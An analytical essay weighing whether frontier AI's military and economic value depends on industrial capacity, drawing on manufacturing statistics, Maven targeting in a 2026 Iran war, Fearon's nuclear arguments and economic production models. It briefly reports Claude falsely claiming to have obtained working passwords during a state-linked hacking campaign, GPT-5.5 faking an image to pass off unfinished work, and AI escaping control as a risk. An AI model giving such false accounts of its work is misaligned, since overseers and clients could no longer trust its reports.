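# Industrial capacity and the military and economic value of frontier AI

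## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. These models write software, prove theorems and draft engineering designs, and governments now treat a lead in them as a source of national power. The United States has that lead, while China, its main rival, manufactures more goods than any other country. Economists, defence analysts and AI researchers disagree about how much the American advantage is worth against the Chinese one. A model produces information, but wars and economies also depend on missiles, ships, power stations and machine parts. Some writers conclude that AI is worth little to a country that cannot build things. If they are right, the United States may depend heavily on its allies' factories and shipyards.

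Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better at that work than the best people. Industrial capacity is the factories, machines, skilled workers, energy and suppliers that determine how much a country can make in a given time. The defence industrial base is the firms and state facilities that make a country's weapons and their parts. The allied industrial base is the manufacturing capacity of US allies and close partners, above all Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European states.

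The claim that AI needs industry has three versions, which differ in strength, and evidence against one may not count against another. The necessity version is that AI has no strategic value without physical capacity to act on it. The dominance version is that AI has some value on its own, for example in hacking or intelligence work, but that this value can never amount to dominance over a rival with factories. The complement version is only that physical capacity raises the value of AI. Two inputs are complements when having more of either makes the other more valuable, as roads make lorries more valuable.

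Let V(A, K) be the strategic value that a state with industrial capacity K gets from AI of quality A, and let D be the value at which a rival can no longer resist. K covers only the capacity to make new things, so a state with K = 0 must rely on the computers, networks and weapons it already owns.

- Necessity: V(A, 0) = 0, however good the AI.
- Dominance: V(A, 0) may exceed zero but stays below D, however good the AI.
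- Complement: ∂²V/∂A∂K > 0, meaning that an improvement in AI brings a larger gain where there is more capacity.

K excludes data centres because every model runs on chips in a building, so including them would make the necessity version true by definition. With data centres excluded, one clear case of AI changing a strategic outcome through existing hardware is enough to refute that version. The dominance version is much harder to test because it limits the value of AI systems that nobody has built yet. Few people would reject the complement version outright, but the size of the effect is an open question. If the effect is strong, a government may gain more from another factory than from a better model. The complement version is also compatible with dominance through software alone, since it puts no limit on V(A, 0).

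Industrial capacity that is fixed over a month can double over a decade, and AI may speed up that growth. In the extreme case, automated factories and robots would build more factories and robots, a self-reinforcing process known as an industrial explosion.

### From a model to a finished product

For a missile that shoots down other missiles, design covers the drawings, simulations, guidance software and prototype tests. Tooling prepares the factory with moulds, dies, fixtures that hold a part still while a machine cuts it, and programs that control the machines. Materials include metals, propellant, chips and magnets, each from suppliers with their own limits. Production means making and checking every unit. Deployment puts the missile on a launcher with a trained crew, spare parts and a link to the radar.

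AI can greatly shorten design, and it can help in later stages by scheduling work or spotting faults. But shortening design does not by itself raise the rate of production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that design takes five years and the finished line then makes 500 missiles a year. An AI that cuts design to one month brings the first missile forward by almost five years but leaves yearly output at 500. To raise output, managers must add machines, shifts or suppliers, or the AI must find a better way to run the line or a design that the same line can make faster. Because a better design can raise output, design and capacity are not wholly separate.

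Surge capacity is the ability to raise output quickly above the peacetime rate. It depends on resources that cost money but earn little in peacetime, such as idle machines, stocks of parts and trained workers who are doing other jobs.

Soon after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, wrote an article for the Modern War Institute that based an argument about victory on the steps that produce a weapon: battlefield observation, ideas, basic science, engineering design, testing, manufacturing and fielding. He argued that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step, and that AGI would make it abundant. Value would then move to whatever stayed scarce: laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that bring data back from combat. Without reports from combat, an AI would be solving the wrong problems. His historical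 example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War that at first had poor range and performed poorly at altitude. Pilots reported the faults, engineers installed the Merlin engine, and the aircraft went on to change the air war.

Lavelle wrote that if AGI is everywhere, victory "may hinge on who can bring digital insights to life the fastest." This depends heavily on rivals having similar AI, in which case the one with the quicker factories has the edge. DeepSeek R1 had come close to the performance of OpenAI's o1, the model whose reasoning technique it adopted, and Lavelle took this as a warning that no country can count on always having the best AI. The conclusion is less secure where one side's AI is far better, since a superior weapon may still win even if it is produced more slowly. Lavelle also gave no measurements of how long each stage takes or how far AI would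 shorten it. His advice to buy short-lived weapons in steady quantities, so that production lines stay open and can switch between designs, holds up whether or not rivals have similar AI.

### Whether AI brings its own factories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to supply the missing capacity. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that did much to shape the American debate, he predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As robotics advanced, labour would become fully automated, and economies might grow by tens of per cent a year. Multiplying robot factories would then give the leader in AI "production capacity to dominate in pure materiel", meaning millions of interceptors and billions of drones. In the notation above, a high A produces a high K. If he is right, the complement version of the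 claim would still be true, but the country with the best AI would soon have the most industry too.

How soon depends on where the growth starts, and his own essay partly supports the other side. Aschenbrenner wrote that if China can do one thing better than the United States, it is building, and that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He was writing about electricity for training AI, but a country that builds quickly could presumably also build robot factories quickly, once it had AI good enough to run them.

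Aschenbrenner also made a bolder conjecture that directly contradicts the dominance version. He suggested that the earliest superintelligences might be enough for a decisive advantage before anyone deployed them widely, through hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces, limited drone swarms aimed at leaders, or new biological weapons. Only the hacking requires no manufacturing. The drones and pathogens would have to be made, though a modest workshop or laboratory might be able to make enough of them.

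He cited the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. The US-led coalition roughly matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The war is good evidence that quality can defeat quantity, but poor evidence that a lead in AI can do without industry, because the coalition's lead had already passed through every stage of the chain. Its guided munitions, night sights and stealth aircraft were built and in the hands of trained units before the war began.

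Jacob Stokes took up the question of conversion in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumed a world in which AGI exists or is imminent and argued that success in building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that has it must apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing them, and sometimes the conversion could prove unworkable. Stokes named five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

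1. faster growth and a larger output from the economy
2. a firmer hold on the information that reaches people around the world
3. armed forces that can do things they could not do before
4. AI that escapes human control or acts on a large scale against its makers' intentions
5. knock-on effects in politics

Growth and military capability depend largely on factories. Influence over information mostly does not, since the networks and phones are already in place, and a loss of control could weaken a country whatever its industry. The list therefore fits poorly with the necessity version and better with the dominance version, although Stokes calls his method "informed speculation" and the list cannot show how large each mechanism's effect would be.

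RAND researchers have modelled these quantities separately, as gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of technology, the intensity of its deployment and hardware capacity. They ask when feedback through the economy turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on the rival. A country can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on the others, which is close to how several analysts describe China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China, short of advanced chips because of US export controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap open-weight models that are close to the frontier, and that it pairs them with its strength in devices and wireless networks. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions but adds that the result also depends on how widely firms adopt AI,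 how well governments design industrial policy and how deep capital markets are.

### Who makes the world's goods

The usual measure of a country's industry is manufacturing value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the value of the materials, parts and services they buy. The table gives World Bank figures compiled by the company Cargoson. The last two rows are sums of Cargoson's country entries.

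| | Value added, 2024 ($ billion) | Share of world, 2024 | Share of world, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,661 | 27.7% | 9.5% |
| United States | 2,913 | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| Japan | 867 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Germany | 830 | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| South Korea | 416 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Rest of the EU | 1,892 | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| United Kingdom and Australia | 388 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

Little has changed since. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) uses World Bank data up to 2025 and gives shares of global manufacturing of roughly 28% for China, 17% for the United States and 5% for Japan.

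The allies in the table made about 26% of the world's manufactures in 2024, slightly less than China alone. Adding the United States brings the total to 43%, more than one and a half times China's, even without Taiwan and Canada, which are missing from Cargoson's list. The allied industrial base is therefore large enough to change the comparison. But the allies' share has also fallen faster than America's, from 45% in 2005.

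But these figures measure value added in dollars, which is an uncertain guide to how many missiles or machine tools a country could make, partly because it depends on prices and exchange rates. In the series that NationStat's *China Manufactura, valor añadido* reproduces, China's value added rises from $3.86 trillion in 2020 to $4.91 trillion in 2021, then falls to $4.66 trillion by 2024. China's factory capacity did not grow by a quarter in one year and then shrink. In yuan, according to Xinhua's *China drives over 30% of global manufacturing growth during 2021-2025* (2025), officials expected a rise of more than 8 trillion over the five years. A weaker yen likewise accounts for some of Japan's apparent decline. And because many goods are cheaper in China, the same dollar figure represents more physical output there.

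The mix of products matters more here. Medium- and high-technology goods made up only 47% of world manufacturing value added in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*; the rest includes food, clothing and paper. Cargoson's American figures for the year to mid-2025 put food, drink and tobacco at $353 billion and primary metals at $73 billion. A high-margin drug also counts for more in value added than a large quantity of low-margin steel.

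*The Hamilton Index, 2026* gives a finer breakdown, comparing ten advanced industries using data for 2022. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that campaigns for American industrial policy. China led in seven of the ten industries. It had 42% of world output in basic metals, 39% in electrical equipment and 33% in machinery, all of which supply other factories. The United States led in information services, pharmaceuticals and "other transportation", a category that combines aircraft with ships. Excluding information services, China's share of advanced output was nearly 29%, while America's had stayed between 17% and 19% for a decade. ITIF concludes that a country without "domestic or allied production capacity" loses much of the economic value of its discoveries, which leaves open the possibility that factories in an allied country would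 be enough.

A country's share of world manufacturing also doesn't measure how sophisticated its industry is. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported the same 27.71% share for 2024 alongside an index from the Chinese Academy of Engineering that puts China in the second tier of manufacturing powers, level with Germany and Japan. Forecasts also need caution. ITIF (2025) highlighted a projection by the UN Industrial Development Organization that China would reach 45% of world manufacturing by 2030 and the United States would fall to 11%. China's share in the World Bank series was about 28% in both 2023 and 2025, so that measure did not yet show the projected rise.

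Value added also measures only what factories produced, so it leaves out spare capacity. Two shipyards of similar size may differ greatly in output because one works one shift and the other works three, and only the one-shift yard has room for a surge. A Brookings review of President Trump's China strategy after one year found no sustained expansion yet in American manufacturing employment, industrial production or capacity utilisation, the share of existing plant in use. Low output does not prove that American factories could produce more in an emergency, because their owners would also need to find the workers, parts and power to run any idle plant.

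## What AI delivers with hardware that already exists

If better AI makes a country's existing computers, networks and weapons more valuable, then industrial capacity is not strictly necessary for benefiting from frontier AI. The remaining question is how much improvement software can deliver before the equipment limits it.

### Paid work

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models over the internet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Most of the money came from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of the data that a model processes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, a full year's revenue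 would be $68 billion, a little over 2% of the value added by American manufacturing. The comparison is rough because revenue, unlike value added, includes the cost of purchased inputs.

AI therefore generates revenue without making goods, but that revenue is an uncertain measure of strategic value. Customers may gain far more from the models than they pay, or they may be paying for experiments they will soon drop. Prices are also falling, so the same work now brings in less revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

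The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to return finished work, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a web application. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

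The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for the newer Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These results did not require exotic equipment. In its tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours on a virtual desktop with more than 30 ordinary professional programs and, when a task needed it, one Nvidia A100, a chip that went on sale in 2020.

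Cost is a tighter limit than hardware here. The average project was worth $600, and the Center capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project reached the cap, a success rate of 15.8% would mean about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the human cost. At a success rate of 41.3%, it would be about $360. Someone must also separate the good work from the bad, and AI is still poor at that. An automated judge passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a reviewer would have had to open the 3D file to see that it contained only a crude shape.

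Success on freelance projects may not carry over to ordinary jobs either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A freelance project usually comes with a complete brief, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is.

Every deliverable in the index is a file. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Even with a perfect model, a jeweller would still have had to cast the metal and set the stone. The index therefore measures the design stage of production and services whose final product is a file. A score of 100% would matter a great deal because those services are a large part of a rich economy, but it would not add any machines to factories.

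### The factories behind the software

All of this work runs on chips made in some of the most demanding factories in the world. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reported that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought on short contracts, which costs far more than capacity under its multi-year deals, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), some $70 billion is due within 12 months. That is roughly a year's revenue at the same rate.

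Gains attributed to "software alone" still depend on data centres, even when K excludes them. How much this dependence matters is partly a question of time. Chips already in place would keep working if every chip factory stopped, and engineers can load a better model onto them without building anything. Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than the previous version and costs customers less, though newer chips could account for some of that improvement. Over several years, the dependence matters more because chips fail or become outdated and growing use requires more of them.

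The type of factory also matters, because chip plants, shipyards and artillery-shell factories cannot make one another's products. China has 28% of world manufacturing but still lacks enough advanced chips, while American firms lead in AI with processors made by allied suppliers, chiefly in Taiwan. The country with the most factories therefore does not necessarily get the most out of AI, although AI does need factories if data centres count as industry.

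Competition, as well as a shortage of computing, can slow an AI company down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) linked Anthropic's slower sales growth to competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese.

### Cyber operations and codebreaking

Hacking uses the target's own networks, so it needs less new equipment than almost any other hostile act. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, mostly with standard hacking tools, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Models have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic now sells one underlying model as Fable,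 which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, which it offers to organisations that apply through a verification programme.

Stealing files is far from enough to defeat a country. The best-known case of physical damage by software predates modern AI. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009 and 2010, without any aircraft crossing the border. But its makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same design, and Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium.

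The political scientist James Fearon expects the effects of much stronger AI to be similarly short-lived. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that a cyberattack could disable the communications of a rival's nuclear forces only temporarily. The attacker would therefore need to follow it with a physical attack or by overthrowing the rival's government. Damage to the weapons themselves could last longer.

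Fearon also expects cyber weapons to make commanders on both sides less sure of their own equipment. When a radar fails, its crew may not know whether the cause is a fault or an intruder, and that doubt makes any complicated operation riskier to start. He sees an important exception if only one side has AI good enough to clear intruders out of its own networks while disabling the enemy's command and targeting systems. That side's conventional forces could gain greatly, at least for a while, though he does not know whether this is realistic. Even with that advantage, the side would need enough aircraft, missiles and troops to use it before the enemy recovered.

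Codebreaking needs even less, since a mathematical method is free to copy. In the Second World War, Polish and then British mathematicians worked out how to recover the settings of Enigma, the German cipher machine. Reading the traffic daily also required machines to search for the settings, and British industry built about 200 of these electromechanical devices, called bombes. A modern attack on a cipher can often run on general-purpose computers that governments and companies already own, so a newly discovered attack may need little else before it can be used.

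Codebreaking can put the physical burden on the defender, who may have to replace ciphers in radios, satellites and bank terminals not designed for easy updating. Some messages can also be encrypted in a way that no mathematics can break. Fearon suggests protecting nuclear orders with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If they use each table only once and keep it secret, a codebreaker has no pattern to find.

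### Software upgrades to weapons in service

An air-defence failure in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates how new software can improve an old weapon. A Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to a third of a second. The radar therefore looked for an incoming Iraqi Scud missile in the wrong part of the sky, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software reached the base the next day. The repair needed no new radar, launcher or interceptor, but it could not give the battery more missiles.

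In Ukraine such changes have become routine. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) describes drone makers and programmers who work directly with front-line units and release new versions within weeks. Software that lets a drone recognise its target also makes the drone less dependent on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Ukrainian targeting draws on satellite images, drone video, mobile phones and hacked security cameras, most of which existed before they were used for war.

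A software upgrade works only if the weapon has a suitable processor and sensor. Cheaper chips are helping, but a missile from the 1980s cannot run a modern vision model unless someone rebuilds its guidance section. Software that doubles an attack drone's hit rate can halve the number of drones needed to destroy a given set of targets. For that task, this is worth as much as doubling production, but each drone can strike only once, so the factory still has to replace every drone used.

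### Targeting in the war on Iran

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the fullest public example of frontier AI in a large war. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, a program from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance video and other intelligence, and contains Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cited press reports that the system proposed and ranked hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates, checked the legal grounds for each strike, and recommended weapons based on stock levels and past results. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper said that such tools had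 cut tasks from hours or days to seconds and that people still made the final decisions.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The software probably accounts for only part of that increase, because an air force can spend months preparing the first day of a campaign. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, while one person did the equivalent for Iran in two weeks. His numbers imply that the work took 600 to 1,200 times less labour, but also that the United States could already prepare a thousand targets in 2003, given enough people and time. Palantir sells the system, so his comparison should also be treated with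 some caution. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that the American military had been bringing AI into this work for nearly a decade, and that the scale and pace were what was new in Iran.

The later weeks are more informative about hardware. By 9 April the forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Excluding the first day, the average was about 300 a day. An opinion article in the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, citing *The Washington Post*, put Maven's capacity at 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before it included language models. If those figures are roughly right, the software could process more than fifteen times as many targets each day as the forces struck.

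Limits on aircraft, crews and munitions are the obvious explanation for the falling strike rate. The campaign was using up missiles that take a long time to replace, and the system's tracking of stock levels is consistent with a shortage. But the rate may also have fallen because commanders had already hit the most valuable fixed targets, and not every target that a program processes is worth a missile. The numbers show that target processing was no longer the bottleneck, but not which other constraint had replaced it.

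These tallies also count strikes whatever the result, so they can include disasters. On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, and American officials told *The New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The finding does not establish that AI chose the target, but faster targeting leaves people less time to catch an error.

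Some of AI's military value is much less visible. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* that much of the effect is bureaucratic, although people picture Iron Man and autonomous weapons. An armed force that needs fewer staff to write its reports and plans benefits without firing or building anything.

Ferguson considers the war an American defeat. He argues that tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day could have found Iran's mobile launchers and protected Gulf shipping, and that the United States lacked them. If he is right, excellent targeting without enough weapons failed to beat a much weaker country, as the dominance version predicts. But his claim about the drones is untested, and Iran would have adapted to them. He also puts much of the blame on procurement rather than on factories. The United States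 is the world's second-largest manufacturer, but it had not ordered drones on that scale. He thinks four things will determine military power: drone factories, AI, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them. He suspects that the last matters most.

### Whether a few weapons could be enough

Having few weapons would not matter if each were decisive, and Aschenbrenner's conjecture about early superintelligence depends on this idea. The war on Iran partly tested the attacks on leaders that he imagined. Israeli missiles killed the country's supreme leader, but the war went on for weeks. Iran's government had successors and dispersed forces. A superintelligence might strike many leaders at once, but others could still take over their posts.

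Fearon argues that AI would be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons only if it could destroy the whole nuclear force before that force could fire, or stop nearly every warhead after launch. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks and hit them at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and programs would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse the full strike. As an illustration, if the plan had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% likely to succeed, the chance that all of them would succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

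An attacker can raise those odds with backups, such as aiming two missiles at each launcher, but this takes more hardware. The defender has cheaper options, such as putting out decoys, moving launchers at random or hiding weapons in places that no missile defence covers. Fearon notes that if a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. The laws of physics would allow the prediction in principle, but the AI would lack the detailed information it needs. He thinks perfect defence is even harder than a perfect first strike, since a country can deliver a bomb by submarine or smuggle it in.

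His argument supports the dominance version, but it also weakens the case for factories. If nuclear weapons protect North Korea from neighbours with vastly larger economies, more industry will not let anyone conquer China or the United States either. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. So D, the point at which a rival can no longer resist, may be out of reach for both AI and industry. AI and industry still matter a great deal in a fight over territory that neither side considers vital.

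Pathogens leave more room for doubt. Fearon notes that the difficulty of making and delivering biological agents in bulk may have held terrorists back, and that an agent that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty. A workshop might then cause damage on a scale that once took an arms industry. Such an agent would be a poor instrument of dominance, because a state that released it could infect its own people, but it would be hard to say that it had "no strategic value".

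Other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues think that beliefs about AI could matter as much as the weapons. Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence, argues that a government could attack a rival's AI projects because it expects them to produce a decisive advantage, whether or not that expectation is correct. AI would then have affected events before it had produced any weapon.

Fearon guesses that the biggest military gain from AI may go to whoever uses it to make their defence industry "radically more efficient and effective than anyone else's". Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to pass through production lines, training and many small decisions by people who disagree with one another. He doubts that better AI will determine who gains most, because that depends largely on how well a society and its government organise themselves.

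### The atomic bomb, the Me 262 and the V-2

The atomic bomb is the natural precedent for a weapon that matters in tiny numbers. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. Producing them cost about $2 billion at the prices of the time and employed around 125,000 people at the peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants produced enriched uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Copper was short, so managers of one process at Oak Ridge borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to use as a conductor.

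The Manhattan Project produced only a few weapons but still needed a great deal of industry. An AI that did all the thinking at Los Alamos for free would have saved about 4% of the project's cost. That figure understates the value of ideas, since scientists also designed the separation plants and the reactors, and a better process might have needed a much smaller plant. The next decisive weapon may also have no step as laborious as separating isotopes, and hostile code certainly has none. Historians dispute how much the bomb itself did to end the war, since the Soviet Union attacked Japan in the same week and an American blockade was already crippling the country.

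Germany designed advanced weapons in the Second World War but got little from them because its economy could not supply what they needed. The Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter regular service, was much faster than any Allied fighter. German factories built about 1,400, but only a few hundred reached combat units. Nickel, chromium and other metals for heat-resistant alloys were so scarce that the engines often lasted only 10 to 25 hours, and Germany was also running out of fuel and trained pilots.

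The V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, could not be stopped in flight, but it carried little explosive. Germany fired about 3,000, each with roughly a tonne. British bombers dropped nearly 5,000 tonnes of bombs on Dortmund in a single raid in March 1945. The V-2 killed thousands of civilians, and thousands of forced labourers died making it, but it did not change the course of the war.

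But the V-2 is weaker evidence for mass production than it seems, because it could hit a city but not a chosen factory. With modern guidance, 3,000 missiles could have done enormous military damage, and with nuclear warheads a handful would have been enough. AI can improve guidance. Both weapons also arrived when Germany was already losing and short of fuel, metals and time, so they are little evidence of what a similar lead would be worth to a country without those shortages.

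### Invention and adoption

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, can improve work almost everywhere. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that their largest gains come when ordinary firms in many industries adopt them, which usually takes decades. For these technologies, he rejects the view, found in many accounts of economic power, that a country rises by inventing and then dominating an important new industry.

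Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in new chemical industries before the First World War, but the United States gained more from spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the late twentieth century, Japan outsold American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers across more of its economy. Ding argues that a few brilliant inventors were not enough, and that the countries that gained most had broad training in the relevant kind of engineering and good links between universities and firms.

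Applied to AI, the theory implies that a lead in frontier models matters less than Washington and Beijing tend to assume. A large industrial base gives AI many uses, but it is not enough, because firms also need people who can fit AI to their work. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China ranked much lower on adopting new technology than on innovation. Rhodium Group describes China as concentrating on spreading cheap models, which suggests that Chinese firms and officials are trying to close that gap.

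Ding's pattern rests on only three historical episodes, and AI could break it by removing the shortage he considers most important, that of trained engineers. If models can do an engineer's work, a country may need fewer engineers to adopt them. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, far faster than electricity spread through factories, although buying tokens is easier than reorganising a plant around AI. Ding's theory is also about how countries become rich and powerful over generations. A war can end long before a technology has spread, so the theory is a better guide to long economic rivalry than to a conflict in the next few years.

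## How fixed physical inputs limit the return to more intelligence

Ding's theory concerns how quickly firms adopt a technology. But even if every firm used excellent AI, the economy would still need people and machines for the tasks AI could not do. Economists use a production function, an equation relating an economy's output to its inputs, to study how much those tasks would limit output.

### When everything else stays the same

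The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when the first input's relative price falls by 1%. If σ is zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies, and the scarcer one limits output. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another but can never fully replace it. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can raise output without limit.

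A constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input the economy uses. Let I be the amount of intelligence work, P the amount of physical work, and s the share of all costs that goes to intelligence work at the start. If P, I and output Y all begin at 1, then:

Y = [(1 − s) × P^((σ−1)/σ) + s × I^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to 1/Y = (1 − s)/P + s/I. The two terms add up like the times for the road and rail parts of a journey, where a faster train shortens only the rail part. If intelligence work makes up 60% of costs and P stays at 1, doubling I from 1 raises output from 1 to 1.43. A tenfold increase raises it to 2.17 and a hundredfold increase to 2.46. Output can't exceed 2.5, however large I becomes.

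Output approaches a ceiling at any σ below 1, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative and the term containing I shrinks towards zero as I grows. The ceiling is (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level of output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and apply it to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%, roughly one ordinary year of American growth.

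The result for cognitive work as a whole depends much more on the assumptions. The 60% above is illustrative because nobody has a firm figure for cognitive work's share of costs. Jones and Tonetti use a third, reasoning that two-thirds of GDP goes to labour and perhaps half of that labour is cognitive. The table shows the ceiling on output, as a multiple of the starting level, for software and for cognitive work at each of these two shares.

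| σ | Software, 2% of costs | Cognitive work, 33% of costs | Cognitive work, 60% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 15.6 |

The function always fits the complement version of the claim about AI and industry, because extra physical input makes extra intelligence more valuable at any finite σ. It cannot test the necessity version, because using it with σ below 1 means assuming that output is zero when P is zero, however much intelligence is available. P is broader than the earlier K, since it includes machines and workers already in place.

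Adding factories runs into the same kind of limit. With intelligence work at 60% of costs and σ at 0.5, a country with unlimited physical inputs but no better intelligence could raise its output only 1.67 times. The value of a lead in AI therefore depends on how far behind the rival is. Suppose the leader has unlimited intelligence and the rival has ten times the starting amount. With equal physical inputs, the leader produces 2.5 times the starting output and the rival 2.17 times, and the rival could close that gap with 18% more physical input. A rival with no AI could not match the leader, however many factories it built. China has a larger manufacturing sector than the United States and models close to the frontier, so it looks more like the first rival, although nobody has measured either country's AI in these units.

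### When workers can move

The ceiling above assumes that people whose work AI takes over contribute nothing afterwards. In practice many would find other jobs, which raises the ceiling a great deal.

Suppose that people do every task at the start, that all tasks matter equally, and that AI then does a share α of them in unlimited quantity. The displaced workers spread out over the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks now has 1/(1 − α) times as many people. Output rises by that factor on top of the earlier gain:

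(1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × (1 − α)^(−1) = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI does 95% of tasks, each remaining task has 20 times as many workers. At σ = 0, where nothing can replace the scarce tasks, output rises 20-fold. At σ = 0.5, the plentiful output of the automated tasks makes up for part of the shortage, which raises output by another factor of 20, to a ceiling of 400 times the starting level. An economy growing at 2% a year would need about 150 years to grow 20-fold and about 300 years to grow 400-fold.

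These figures generously assume that anyone can do any remaining task equally well, and that twenty times as many people on a task produce twenty times as much. In practice, an accountant who moves to a shipyard has to learn to weld, and the yard has to find more docks, cranes and steel for its new staff. The ceiling for fixed inputs is probably the better guide over a few months, but the higher ceiling becomes more plausible over decades.

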